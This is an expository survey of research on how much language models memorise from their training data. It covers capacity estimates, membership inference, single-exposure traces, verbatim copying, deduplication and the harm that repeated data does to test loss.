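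Nor does a model always fill its capacity before it generalises. Song and Ye trained small models on division in modular arithmetic, where the numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Some had an estimated capacity well above what they needed to store the training answers, yet they solved new problems as soon as they had fitted the old ones. For models of this size, learning the rule took fewer passes than storing an equal amount of random data. Whether a model stores its training set therefore depends on the relative speed of the two kinds of learning as well as on capacity. (On the same kind of task, larger models fitted the training answers long before they could solve new problems, which researchers call grokking.)

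### What capacity implies for a single pass

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Divided evenly over a training corpus of 15 trillion tokens, this is about 0.002 bits per token. Even if the model could use all 16 bits of every parameter for storage, it would hold less than 0.01 bits per token.

Even with an average this low, the model can store some passages whole. If a good reference model needs 3 bits per token, storing a 1,000-token passage takes 3,000 bits, and the full capacity would hold 9.6 million such passages, or about 0.06% of the corpus. The average would still be 0.002 bits per token, with 3 bits for each token in those passages and none for the rest. In practice, some of the capacity goes to general knowledge, and which passages a model stores depends heavily on how often they recur.

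The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter also comes from models trained on the same data many times. Morris and colleagues trained each model for a million steps, and in the runs of Tan and colleagues shown above, each string was used in training 8,000 to 32,000 times. Capacity measured this way is an upper limit on what a model stores in a single pass, not an estimate of that amount.

Filling that capacity takes a great deal of repetition. Song and Ye found that the number of passes their small models needed to fit random labels grew exponentially with *f*, the share of the estimated capacity that the labels would fill:

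passes ≈ 12 exp(11.1 *f*)

This gives about 15 passes at 2% of capacity and about 3,100 at 50%. Storing facts also takes many exposures. Basareh and colleagues point out that Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits per parameter was for 1,000 exposures to each fact, and that it fell to 1 bit with 100 exposures.

In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) studied single-pass training by asking how short a file could reproduce a trained model. A teacher model trains on real text, while a student model trains on samples of its own output, selected so that they follow the teacher's distribution. The file records only the selections. Each one takes roughly as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, so it takes almost none where the two already agree. Anyone with the file can repeat the student's training exactly.

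For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio often recommended for making the best use of computing power, the file's size was around 1 bit per parameter, and this figure fell as models grew. It covers both general knowledge and anything specific to the data, so these models used well under 3.6 bits per parameter in total.

But the file describes the student, which never trained on the real text. The teacher could have stored details of particular passages without the student picking them up. The result is therefore good evidence that a model's general ability takes up little of its capacity, but weaker evidence about how much a model stores from one pass over real text. The eight-billion-parameter model above is also a different case, because it trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

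### Testing whether an example was in the training set

Membership inference is the attempt to tell whether a given example was in a model's training set. The simplest test guesses that it was if the model's loss on it is low. Morris and colleagues measured the success of such tests with the F1 score, which combines the share of "member" guesses that are right with the share of members found. On equal numbers of members and non-members, random guessing scores 0.5. They fitted the law

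F1 ≈ ½ [1 + c₁ S(c₂(C/n + c₃))]

where C is the model's capacity in bits, n the number of training examples, S an S-shaped curve and c₁, c₂ and c₃ fitted constants. Success depends on the capacity available per example. When this is large the test is nearly perfect, and when it is small the test does little better than guessing. Their experiments covered models from 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters.

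In the example of eight billion parameters, splitting the corpus into 64-token passages gives about 234 billion passages, which leaves the model 0.12 bits of capacity for each. The law therefore predicts that a test based on loss would fail for a typical passage. Because the law describes averages, the test could still succeed on passages that the model has stored.

A stronger test than the simple one compares the attacked model's loss on an example with the losses of reference models that trained on that example and of others that did not. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained 128 reference models for each attack, on random halves of a pool of web text. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member.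 Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

After one pass at 20 tokens per parameter, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699 for models of 10 million to one billion parameters, so one pass leaves a weak but detectable trace. These models all have the same capacity per token, which suggests their scores should be similar. Hayes and colleagues expected this too, but the scores rose and fell with size in no clear pattern.

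The test was easier after a model of 44 million parameters made two passes over half of a dataset (AUC 0.744) than after it made one pass over the full dataset (AUC 0.620). The model processed the same number of tokens both times, but the two-pass run also used half as many examples, so the comparison does not separate the effect of repetition from that of dataset size.

In single-pass training, smaller datasets did not always make training examples easier to identify. For a model of 140 million parameters, the AUC for membership inference peaked at 0.753 with about a million examples and was below 0.7 for much smaller and much larger datasets. The law of Morris and colleagues predicts instead that membership inference keeps getting more successful as the dataset shrinks. A likely reason is that one pass over a small dataset is too short a training run for the model to use much of its capacity.

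Identifying a member of the training set is also much easier than recovering its text. Among the 1,000 examples that the test rated most likely to be members, 713 were. Hayes and colleagues then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated its chance of generating the next 50. Even the member easiest to extract would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A few bits of information about a passage can be enough to show that the model trained on it, but reproducing the passage takes nearly all the information in it.

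### How the choice of reference changes the answer

Random strings come from a known distribution, but for text the estimated number of memorised bits depends on the reference model. If the reference model is weaker than the trained model, ordinary knowledge of the language counts as memorisation. If the reference model has trained on the same passages, whatever it has stored of them counts as general knowledge, and the estimate is too low.

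*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of reference. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its records, and the model needs 160 bits to encode one 64-token passage from them. The table gives invented but plausible code lengths in bits for the same passage under each reference, with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens.

| Reference | Cost of the passage in bits | Bits counted as memorised |
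|---|---|---|
| Every token equally likely | 704 | 544 |
| A general language model | 250 | 90 |
| The same model trained on the other half of the records | 200 | 40 |

If the reference assigns equal probabilities, the model's knowledge of English counts as memorisation. Using a general language model as the reference removes that knowledge but still counts the hospital's standard phrases. The third reference removes these phrases too, because both halves of the records contain them. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues prefer this reference, and show that the average difference in log probability between the two models, before any cut-off at zero, equals the expected gap between test loss and training loss. Like the leave-one-out score, this reference can miss duplicated passages, because copies may fall into both halves.

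The choice of memorisation measure can reverse the order in which a model appears to memorise its examples. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on strings from an artificial grammar and tracked a common, a less common and a rare string. With a fixed loss threshold, the model memorised the common string first, at pass 6, and the other two at passes 10 and 12. When they compared its loss on each string with that of a model trained without the string, the order was reversed. A common string shares most of its structure with other strings, so a model can predict it well without training on it, and training on the string itself takes longer to make a difference.

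Ghosh and colleagues propose the strictest of these baselines, which is the lowest loss a model reaches on the string at any point when trained without that string. Only a loss below that level counts as memorisation. In most of their experiments, they avoid retraining the model for every string by using a held-out string of similar frequency instead, which an artificial grammar makes easy to find.

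## What one exposure leaves in a model

In the late 2010s, developers often trained language models for dozens of passes over the same text. In *One Epoch Is All You Need*, Komatsuzaki (2019) listed 100 passes for GPT, 40 for BERT and 70 to 120 for the Sparse Transformer. Komatsuzaki argued that developers who can collect more text should instead make one pass over a larger set, and wrote that "no overfitting occurs" in single-pass training. This reasoning was an informal version of Aitchison's later argument that fresh examples are as good as draws from the underlying density.

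Komatsuzaki compared ten passes over 45 million tokens with one pass over 450 million, using a model with 45 million parameters. Both runs lasted 65,000 steps, but the single-pass run matched the other's best loss after about 20,000. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to hinder memorisation, only slowed single-pass training, so Komatsuzaki advised leaving it out. Lesci, Meister and colleagues noted in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) that developers often trained language models with a single pass over web-scale text.

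The loss curve of a single-pass run can't show what the model keeps from each example, because training computes the loss on a batch before using that batch to update the weights. To find out what the model stored, researchers have to measure its loss on earlier examples again.

One exposure to a text may slightly lower a model's loss on it, enable the model to output a fact from it, or enable the model to copy a passage word for word. These effects require very different amounts of information. Suppose a model gives a person's name a probability of 1 in 4,000 in the right context, and one exposure doubles this to 1 in 2,000. The loss on the name falls by one bit, but the model will still almost never produce it. To copy a 64-token passage, a model that always picks the most probable token has to rank the right token first 64 times in a row.

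### A lower loss

In *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, Howard and Whitaker (2023) describe a sign that a language model can store examples after seeing them once. They noticed it while fine-tuning a model (training an existing model further on a narrower task) with three passes over a set of multiple-choice science questions. The training loss dropped suddenly from about 0.8 to 0.5 when the second pass began, and from 0.5 to under 0.2 when the third began. It hardly improved within the second and third passes.

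The weights are almost the same in the last batch of one pass and the first batch of the next. The main difference is that the model has already seen the questions in the later batch, so general improvement can't easily explain a sudden drop in loss. Howard and Whitaker first suspected a bug in their software library, but other developers had seen the same pattern with their own training code.

A second experiment linked the drop to the learning rate. The model made two passes over the questions in the same order, and in each pass the learning rate rose over the first tenth and then gradually fell. The loss did not drop immediately in the second pass, because the model had first trained on the opening questions at a low learning rate. It then fell sharply on questions first used at high learning rates, and rose again on those from the end of the first pass, when the rate had fallen. A bug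 or a general improvement in skill would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

The model may still store little about each question. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy in natural logarithms, a fall from 0.8 to 0.5 is about 0.4 bits per question, which raises the typical probability of the right answer from 45% to 61%. The experiment does not show that the model could recite a question. It also concerns fine-tuning, where far less data comes between exposures than in pretraining (the initial training on a large general corpus). Howard and Whitaker presented memorisation as a hypothesis and invited other explanations.

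Lesci and colleagues measured the effect in pretraining with difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics. They compared how much a model improved on sequences after training on them with how much it improved on held-out sequences over the same period:

trace = [L_c(trained) − L_b(trained)] − [L_c(held-out) − L_b(held-out)]

where L is the average log-likelihood of a sequence, *b* is the last checkpoint before the exposure and *c* is a later one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log-likelihood rises from −5,000 to −4,700 for the trained sequences and from −5,020 to −4,740 for the held-out ones. The trace is then 300 − 280 = 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), or about 0.01 nats per token in a sequence of 2,048 tokens.

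They applied this to Pythia, a family of open language models with published training data and checkpoints. They studied eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, during the first pass over a deduplicated corpus. Every group of sequences left some trace at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, but by the end of the pass many groups had no statistically detectable trace. Each estimate was an average over about 100 sequences, so it could have missed a small trace or a few sequences that the model stored well. The membership tests of Hayes and colleagues also detected a weak trace after one pass. Together, these results are good evidence that a single exposure can lower the loss on an example.

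Natural variation between examples can easily hide such a small effect. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (November 2026), Yang, Sehgal and Bayati planted rainfall records, each a 576-day window, in a training set of 9,890 windows and trained several existing forecasting models further on it. They counted a planted window as standing out if its loss fell more than the losses of 95% of 400 similar windows not used in training. For each number of exposures, they checked ten windows planted as exact copies.

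After one exposure, one of the ten windows stood out for the largest Chronos model and none did for the smaller TimesFM model. Each window has a 5% chance of standing out by luck, so at least one of the ten would do so about 40% of the time. The table gives the smallest number of exposures at which exact copies became detectable, either because at least four of the ten windows stood out or because the ten improved significantly more on average than the other windows.

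| Model | Parameters | Exposures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos | 709 million | 8 |
| TimesFM 1.0 | 200 million | 9 |
| TimesFM 2.0 | 500 million | 10, the fewest tested |
| Chronos | 46 million | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | one size only | 80 |
| Moirai | small version | none found up to 320 |

These are thresholds for a detectably better fit, not for day-for-day copying. They also don't rule out an effect from one exposure, because with only ten windows, the true share standing out after one exposure could have been as high as 45% for Chronos and 31% for TimesFM. Yang and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Schaeffer and colleagues that a single copy of a test set in a language model's pretraining data lowered the model's loss on that test set. Averaging over a whole test set can reveal an effect that is too small to see in ten windows.

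Planted copies made up 19% of this training set, and the models trained on nothing else afterwards. Both conditions should make the copies easier to store than in pretraining, so Yang and colleagues suspect that pretraining would require more exposures, but they have not tested this.

### A recoverable fact

A model's loss on a passage could fall because the model has learned only the wording. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues tested whether a model also learns the content. They inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, into the pretraining data of OLMo, an open language model. At every step, they measured the log probability that the model gave to a missing phrase in three kinds of sentence: one copied from the passage, one paraphrasing the passage, and one that required combining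 several statements.

After a single exposure, the log probability of all three sentences rose, most for the copied sentence and least for the one that required combining statements. One exposure therefore leaves some information about a passage's meaning as well as its wording. The rise took several steps, because the optimiser's momentum keeps applying part of an update after the batch has passed. The increase then began to fade.

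This does not yet mean that the model can produce the fact. Chang and colleagues propose that each exposure adds a small gain in probability, and that a fact appears in the model's output only once enough gains have accumulated. They tracked probabilities and did not test whether the model would produce an invented fact unprompted after one exposure. In the fast.ai experiment, the model only had to choose between a few answers, so a gain of a fraction of a bit could change its choice. One exposure is more likely to make a fact recoverable when the model already assigns the right answer a reasonable probability than when it has to produce an unfamiliar name.

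### How the trace fades

After an exposure, each later batch changes the same weights to fit other examples. Some of these changes happen to help with the old example and others damage what the model stored about it, but any recovery is accidental unless similar text comes up again.

Chang and colleagues measured how much of the gain in log probability survived after ten exposures. The surviving share *R* fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of later steps *t*:

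R(t₂) ≈ R(t₁) − a log(t₂/t₁)

Going from 10 to 100 later steps therefore lowers *R* as much as going from 100 to 1,000. They call the point where the extended line reaches zero the learnability threshold. If the exposures to a fact are further apart than this, the model loses each gain before the next exposure and never learns the fact, however long it trains.

The measurements on Pythia cast doubt on complete forgetting. Lesci and colleagues found that the average trace levelled off after about 25,000 steps. The two groups used different models, and one measured short phrases while the other measured whole sequences. Even so, a line fitted to the early decline is weak evidence that the gain eventually reaches zero.

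The strength of the trace also depends on when the model sees the sequence. At the end of the pass, Pythia's strongest traces came from the most recent sequences. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains this, since it starts high and then falls. At a high rate, each example leaves a strong initial trace but also overwrites more of the earlier ones. Examples near the end leave weaker initial traces, but little training follows to disturb them. The researchers recommend placing text early in training if a model should use it but not memorise it.

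An earlier study of Pythia, led by Stella Biderman, found no effect of position. Lesci and colleagues attribute this to differences in metrics and statistical methods. Biderman, Khan and other colleagues have since accepted that later data has more influence (*Position*, 2026).

Larger models store more from each exposure and keep it longer. Lesci and colleagues estimated that exposure left no lasting trace in the smallest Pythia model. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter one. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) had already reported that larger models need fewer exposures to memorise their training data, even at the same learning rate.

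When Chang and colleagues cut OLMo's batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure to a text raised its log probability by more, but the gain faded faster. This is probably because each example contributes a larger share of the gradient in a smaller batch, so both the exposure and the later examples that overwrite it change the model more.

### A verbatim copy

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can reproduce a passage verbatim after seeing it once. They took Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters that had already been trained for 80,000 steps and trained them for 200 more, with a new passage in the first batch. The passages were 256 tokens long and came from web pages published after the cut-off date of Pythia's training data. Every ten steps, they prompted the model with parts of the passage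 and recorded the longest continuation it reproduced exactly.

With batches of 128, the larger model's best result averaged only 12 tokens, and larger batches gave shorter matches. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the tokens of a passage, the model reproduced only about five of them. Pythia's batches contained 1,024 sequences, so the researchers consider it extremely unlikely that models smaller than 6.9 billion parameters can copy an arbitrary passage after a single exposure.

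Their setup probably favoured copying because they restarted the optimiser, which they say gives the first few batches too much influence. The model may also have predicted some of the 12 tokens without having memorised them.

Yet searches of training data do find sequences that seem to occur very rarely and that the finished model can reproduce. Huang and colleagues found that 94% of the sequences the 6.9-billion-parameter model had memorised in their sample occurred at least once in every five million training examples. They inspected the remaining 6% by hand.

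| Kind of sequence | Share of the rare cases |
|---|---|
| Template whose variable parts are usually in the prompt | 54% |
| Variant of another text in spacing, punctuation or wording | 21% |
| Ordered or repeating pattern, such as a list of numbers | 17% |
| Combination of frequent patterns | 8% |

In some cases, the search for exact matches had missed other versions of the text. In others, a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the sequence could already generate it. For example, a model can complete a standard licence notice with a new company's name if the prompt contains the name.

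*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) found the same problem in other models. In the largest OPT and Llama models, 55% to 90% of the sequences that a standard test would label as memorised were statistically common text. The share was still around 40% in a test set of sequences that each occur only once in the training data. Common wording does not explain the other 60% or so. Some of those sequences may have close variants elsewhere in the corpus, but others could be real copies from one exposure.

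Predictable text is also easier to store, because the model has less to learn about it. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports that models more readily memorise sequences of low intrinsic dimension after few exposures, while sequences of high intrinsic dimension usually need many. A sequence has low intrinsic dimension when the model's internal representations of it vary in relatively few directions.

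Huang and colleagues found that later checkpoints memorised longer stretches of text than earlier ones from the same number of exposures, but Chang and colleagues found that later checkpoints gained no more log probability from each exposure. These findings may both hold because a better-trained model starts with higher probabilities for the correct tokens, so an equal gain can make more of them the model's top prediction.

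### Passages that reappear without another exposure

In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) argue that tests for copying can miss stored text. They found passages that a model failed to reproduce at one checkpoint but reproduced later, although they found no further copy in the training data. They call this latent memorisation.

One study tested two open models, Pythia with one billion parameters and Amber with seven billion. To exclude repetitive text, it used only passages that a standard compression program could not shrink by more than 20%. It gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted the edits needed to turn the model's continuation into the true next 64 tokens. The models reproduced very few of the passages at any checkpoint. The number of edits for individual passages rose and fell between checkpoints, but the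 average showed no clear trend.

Duan and colleagues then selected passages for which Pythia's continuation was more than 50 edits from the true text at step 10,000 but came within 10 edits at some point in the next 10,000 steps. They made 200 copies of the step-10,000 model, added a little random noise to every weight in each copy, and kept the continuation closest to the true text for each passage. For the selected passages, these continuations were about as close to the true text as those of the model at step 19,000. Adding noise did not recover passages that the model had trained on but never learned to reproduce, or passages that it had not yet trained on. Sampling 200 continuations from the unaltered model at each of four levels of randomness did not reliably recover the selected passages either.

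Duan and colleagues report these results as distributions, without an overall recovery rate, so it is unclear how often a passage remains recoverable after one exposure. Picking the best of 200 continuations also requires knowing the true text. The authors suggest a simpler test based on the model's loss, which was much lower on the latent passages than on the others and can be measured without altering the weights.

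The latent passages, unlike the unseen ones, were chosen because the model later reproduced them. They may therefore simply be easier to predict, which would also explain their lower loss.

Two of the paper's examples support this. One is an automated chat reply telling Spanish speakers where to get help with the Ubuntu operating system, and the other is a website disclaimer. Both look like texts that exist in many versions. In the chat example, the model's later continuations include instructions that are not in the training passage, which suggests that it had learned from another version of the reply. The search for repeats counted only matches of at least 30 tokens, so it could miss reworded versions. Compression measures repetition within a passage, not how common the passage is.

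A stronger control would use passages the model had never trained on but also came to reproduce at a later checkpoint. If noise recovered those equally well, the effect would not require storage from a single exposure.

### Recitation and recollection

Fully trained models reproduce some rare sequences. In September 2026, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues compared two kinds of memorisation in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. Recitation is reproducing sequences that occur more than five times in the training data, and recollection is reproducing those that occur up to five times. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly.

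They examined how each training example's contribution to an update changes the loss on a given sequence:

change in loss = −‖Φ‖ ‖u‖ cos(Φ, u)

Here Φ is the gradient of the loss on the sequence, averaged over the step, and *u* is the part of the update that comes from the training example, signed so that gradient descent subtracts it from the weights. That part of the update lowers the loss on the sequence when the cosine between Φ and *u* is positive, and raises it when the cosine is negative. For the model with one billion parameters, the average cosines over most of training were as follows.

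| Sequences | Cosine with the sequence's own update | Cosine with updates from other data |
|---|---|---|
| Recited | 0.3 to 0.4 | negative, and falling |
| Recollected | about 0.25 | around zero |
| Not memorised | about 0.18 | around zero |

Training on other data tends to overwrite recited sequences, so the model needs repeated exposures to retain them. Such training mostly doesn't overwrite recollected sequences, which may be why the model retains them with few copies. The overwriting was weaker in larger models, consistent with their slower forgetting. These results are averages over 32 sequences of each type. Eichin and colleagues simulated the exposures at saved checkpoints without the optimiser's momentum.

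The test for copying is also fragile. When Eichin and colleagues repeated it on sequences that an earlier study had listed as memorised, between 10% and 20% failed, probably because of small numerical differences between computer systems.

The recollection group includes sequences with up to five copies, so recollection is not evidence of storage from one exposure. The timing also suggests that predictability plays a large part. By step 1,000 of 143,000, the loss was already lower on recollected sequences than on unmemorised ones. If the copies are spread randomly through training, a sequence with five copies has less than a 5% chance of having appeared by then, so most of the early difference must come from related text or easily predicted patterns. A few exposures may be enough for the model to memorise the remaining tokens, but it would take a separate test on sequences with exactly one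 copy to show whether a single exposure is enough.

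## Repeated passages inside a corpus read once

Even in a single pass over a corpus, a model trains on a passage as many times as the passage occurs. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, a collection of about 360 million web pages. If the pages are shuffled, a copy comes up about once every 5,900 pages. With 1,000 pages per batch, a model trains on the sentence roughly every sixth step, so it has little time to forget the sentence between copies.

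C4's developers had already deleted repeated paragraphs, but comparing whole paragraphs misses a sentence repeated inside paragraphs that otherwise differ. Lee and colleagues searched in two other ways. To find exact repeats, they sorted every position in the corpus by the text that follows it. Copies of a passage then sit next to each other in the list, and a single scan finds every repeated passage of at least 50 tokens. To find near-duplicates, they broke each document into overlapping five-token sequences and compared the sets. If two documents share a proportion *s* of their combined sequences, the search marks them as a possible match with probability

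1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

This is over 99% when *s* is 0.8 but under 2% when *s* is 0.6. A slower comparison then checks each possible match.

| Corpus | Documents with a near-duplicate | Tokens in exactly repeated passages |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 13.6% | 19.4% |
| LM1B (single news sentences) | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| English Wikipedia | 0.4% | 2.8% |

Much of the repeated text in C4 came from templates, such as flight adverts that differ only in the cities and dates. The largest group of near-duplicates contained 250,933 pages. About 4.6% of C4's validation documents and 14.4% of RealNews's also had a near-duplicate in the training set. A model that has memorised the training copies can predict these documents well, so held-out loss can understate overfitting.

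### Copies and copying

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) generated large amounts of text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and searched it for 100-character passages from the training data. A passage with ten copies in the training data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its corpus would have generated it ten times as often.

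Part of the explanation is probably that the probabilities of individual tokens multiply. A hundred characters of English is about 25 tokens, so raising each token's probability from 0.50 to 0.66 makes the whole passage about 1,000 times more likely.

The kind of text also matters, because passages with many copies are often notices and templates, which are easier to predict than ordinary prose. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes roughly tripled regeneration at every level of duplication. If regeneration follows a power law, the tenfold comparison implies that doubling the number of copies multiplies regeneration by eight. Both changes double the exposures, so the difference suggests that exposure alone does not explain why regeneration rises so steeply with copies. This is only a rough check, because later passes also come at a different stage of training.

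In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested whether models could continue a passage given its beginning. They sampled passages that occur between 2 and 900 times in the Pile, the training corpus of the GPT-Neo models, taking 1,000 passages for each narrow range of counts. A passage counted as memorised if the model's most probable continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly. The share of passages memorised rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies.

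Given the same prompts, GPT-2, which had trained on different web pages, completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of GPT-Neo's successes therefore depended on its training data rather than on the text being predictable. The largest GPT-Neo model also reproduced more of the passages when the prompt was longer, rising from 33% with 50 tokens of context to 65% with 450.

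These studies used duplicates that were already in the data. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, controlled the number of copies themselves. They planted email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data and then prompted each model with the text that preceded them. In one experiment, they used the same 50 items at every level of repetition with Gemma 2, a model with two billion parameters:

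| Copies of each item | Items recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 50 | 98% |

Because the items stayed the same, differences in the text can't explain the rise. Training lasted up to three passes, so five copies meant up to 15 exposures. The number of copies needed also varied widely between models. In the main experiment, which used different items at each level, 64% of the items repeated ten times could be recovered from Llama 3.2 but almost none from Gemma 3, although both have about a billion parameters.

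Models may learn a fact better from varied documents than from repeated wording. In *FictionalQA* (2025), Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues fine-tuned language models on ordinary web text mixed with documents about invented events, which made up 5% of each batch on average. Some models trained on concise lists of facts about each event, and others on varied documents such as news articles and blog posts. There were fewer lists, so the models saw each one more often, yet the lists improved answers to questions about the events the least. When the invented documents made up half or all of the training data, the models seemed only to memorise the text verbatim.

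The largest known cases of copying from language models with publicly downloadable weights are books. Cooper and colleagues reported in 2025 that Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel and of George Orwell's *1984*. The largest models they tested had not memorised most books. Repetition is a likely cause, because famous novels circulate online in quotations and pirated copies. Meta has not released the training data, so outside researchers can't count the copies.

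### Removing the copies

Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 before and after removing duplicates. Three groups then used different methods to measure the effect on copying.

| Study | What the test counts | Reduction in copying |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | share of unprompted output that is copied | about 10 times |
| Kandpal and colleagues | distinct 400-character passages in unprompted output | about 20 times |
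| Carlini and colleagues | passages with fewer than 35 copies that the model completes from a prompt | 3 times |

Prompts can bring out text that a model would almost never produce unprompted, which may be why the last reduction is smaller. Carlini and colleagues found that removing repeats had no benefit for passages that had occurred more than about 100 times in the original corpus. They suspect that the search missed many slightly different versions. For example, a template with a new company name in every copy may have no exact repeat of 50 tokens.

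Removing duplicates did not make the models worse at predicting text. In some tests it lowered perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by up to 10%. It also shrank the corpora by up to 19%, which saves computing time.

Carlini and colleagues also tested OPT, a family of models trained on a deduplicated corpus that overlaps with the Pile. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorised a smaller share of the Pile than a GPT-Neo model with 125 million. OPT's corpus also differs from the Pile in other ways, so the researchers could not tell how much of the difference in memorisation was due to deduplication.

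Another defence is to limit how much each training example can change the model. Noor and colleagues capped the size of each example's gradient and added random noise, a method called differentially private training. They recovered none of the planted items, even those with 50 copies. However, some models became much less accurate. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 3.2's accuracy fell from 79% to 47%, where guessing gives about 33%.

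### Damage to the rest of the model

Repeated text can also make a model worse at predicting other text. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) first measured this in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* by repeating a small part of the training data many times and using the rest once. When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that the copies made up 10% of training, a model with 800 million parameters performed only as well as one with 400 million.

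Test loss depended on both the number of copies and their share of training. When copies made up 90% of training and each repeated text occurred between 100 and 10,000 times, the loss fell, rose and then fell again. At a 50% share, a long plateau replaced the rise.

Hernandez and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens. By later standards, this gave the small models far too much data and the large ones too little. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (June 2026) instead scaled the data with model size in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on educational web pages, with 5 to 80 tokens per parameter. Repeated documents always made up 10% of the tokens, so more copies of each meant fewer distinct documents in that 10%.

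An intermediate number of copies did the most damage. At its worst, the loss was between 1.0% and 4.2% higher than without repetition. To express this as wasted computing, Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a curve to the runs without repetition:

L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10⁵ × C^(−0.317)

Here L is the test loss and C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Inverting the curve gives the compute a run without repetition would need to reach a given loss. The table compares the smallest and largest models, both trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

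| | 34 million parameters | 344 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 680 million | 6.9 billion |
| Most damaging number of copies | about 1,400 | about 155 |
| Distinct tokens repeated | about 50,000 | about 4.5 million |
| Computing wasted in the worst run | 19% | 33% |

The copies must have interfered with what the models learned from the other 90% of the tokens, because copies that were merely useless would have wasted only about 10% of the compute.

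The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. The curve rests on six runs, and the researchers trained only one model for each setting. They also fitted the most damaging number of copies as

R = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × N^(−0.96)

where N is the number of parameters. For a model with eight billion parameters, this gives about seven copies. That is far beyond the range they tested, and Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against using the formula to predict results for very large models. It does suggest that the repetition to worry about in a large model may be a modest number of copies of a large amount of text.

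### Does storage displace general learning?

Hernandez and colleagues suspected that repetition does the most damage when a model can store the repeated text, but only by using much of its capacity. Test loss peaked when models began to memorise the repeated data, which supports a link with storage. With 122 repetitions, models followed the usual scaling law up to about 100 million parameters, but larger ones performed worse than it predicted. Perhaps the smaller models stored too little of the repeated text for it to do much harm.

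However, the most damaging sets in the 2026 experiments look too small to fill a model. The 344-million-parameter model's test loss of about 3.0 corresponds to about 4.3 bits per token, so storing 4.5 million tokens takes about 20 million bits. That is less than 2% of the model's capacity at the earlier estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter. For the smallest model, the share is about 0.3%.

The most damaging set of repeated passages was about 90 times larger for a model ten times larger, but it should have been only about ten times larger if capacity determined its size. How quickly a model memorises may be a better explanation, since larger models need fewer exposures to memorise a text. These estimates don't rule out displacement, because much of a model's measured capacity may not be available during a short training run.

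Chudnovsky and colleagues show how a small repeated set can do harm without filling the model. In their example, linear regression predicts a number from some features of each example, but other features that affect the number are hidden. To the learner, the hidden part looks like noise. Across many different examples, this noise tends to average out. Across *r* copies of one example, the noise is identical and adds up. The resulting increase in expected test error, in units of the variance of the hidden part, is

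tr[ B⁻¹ (C_u + r²C_d) B⁻¹ ], with B = C_u + rC_d

where tr again sums the diagonal entries. C_u and C_d add up the products of visible features over the unique examples and over one copy of each repeated example. Copying multiplies an example's weight in the fit by *r*, but multiplies its contribution to the noise by *r*².

The table applies the formula to a simple case with 100 visible features and 10,000 training rows, 1,000 of which hold repeated examples. The calculations assume that the unique examples cover all directions equally. The last three rows of the table also assume that the repeated examples point in different directions.

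| Copies of each example | Distinct repeated examples | Added test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.019 |

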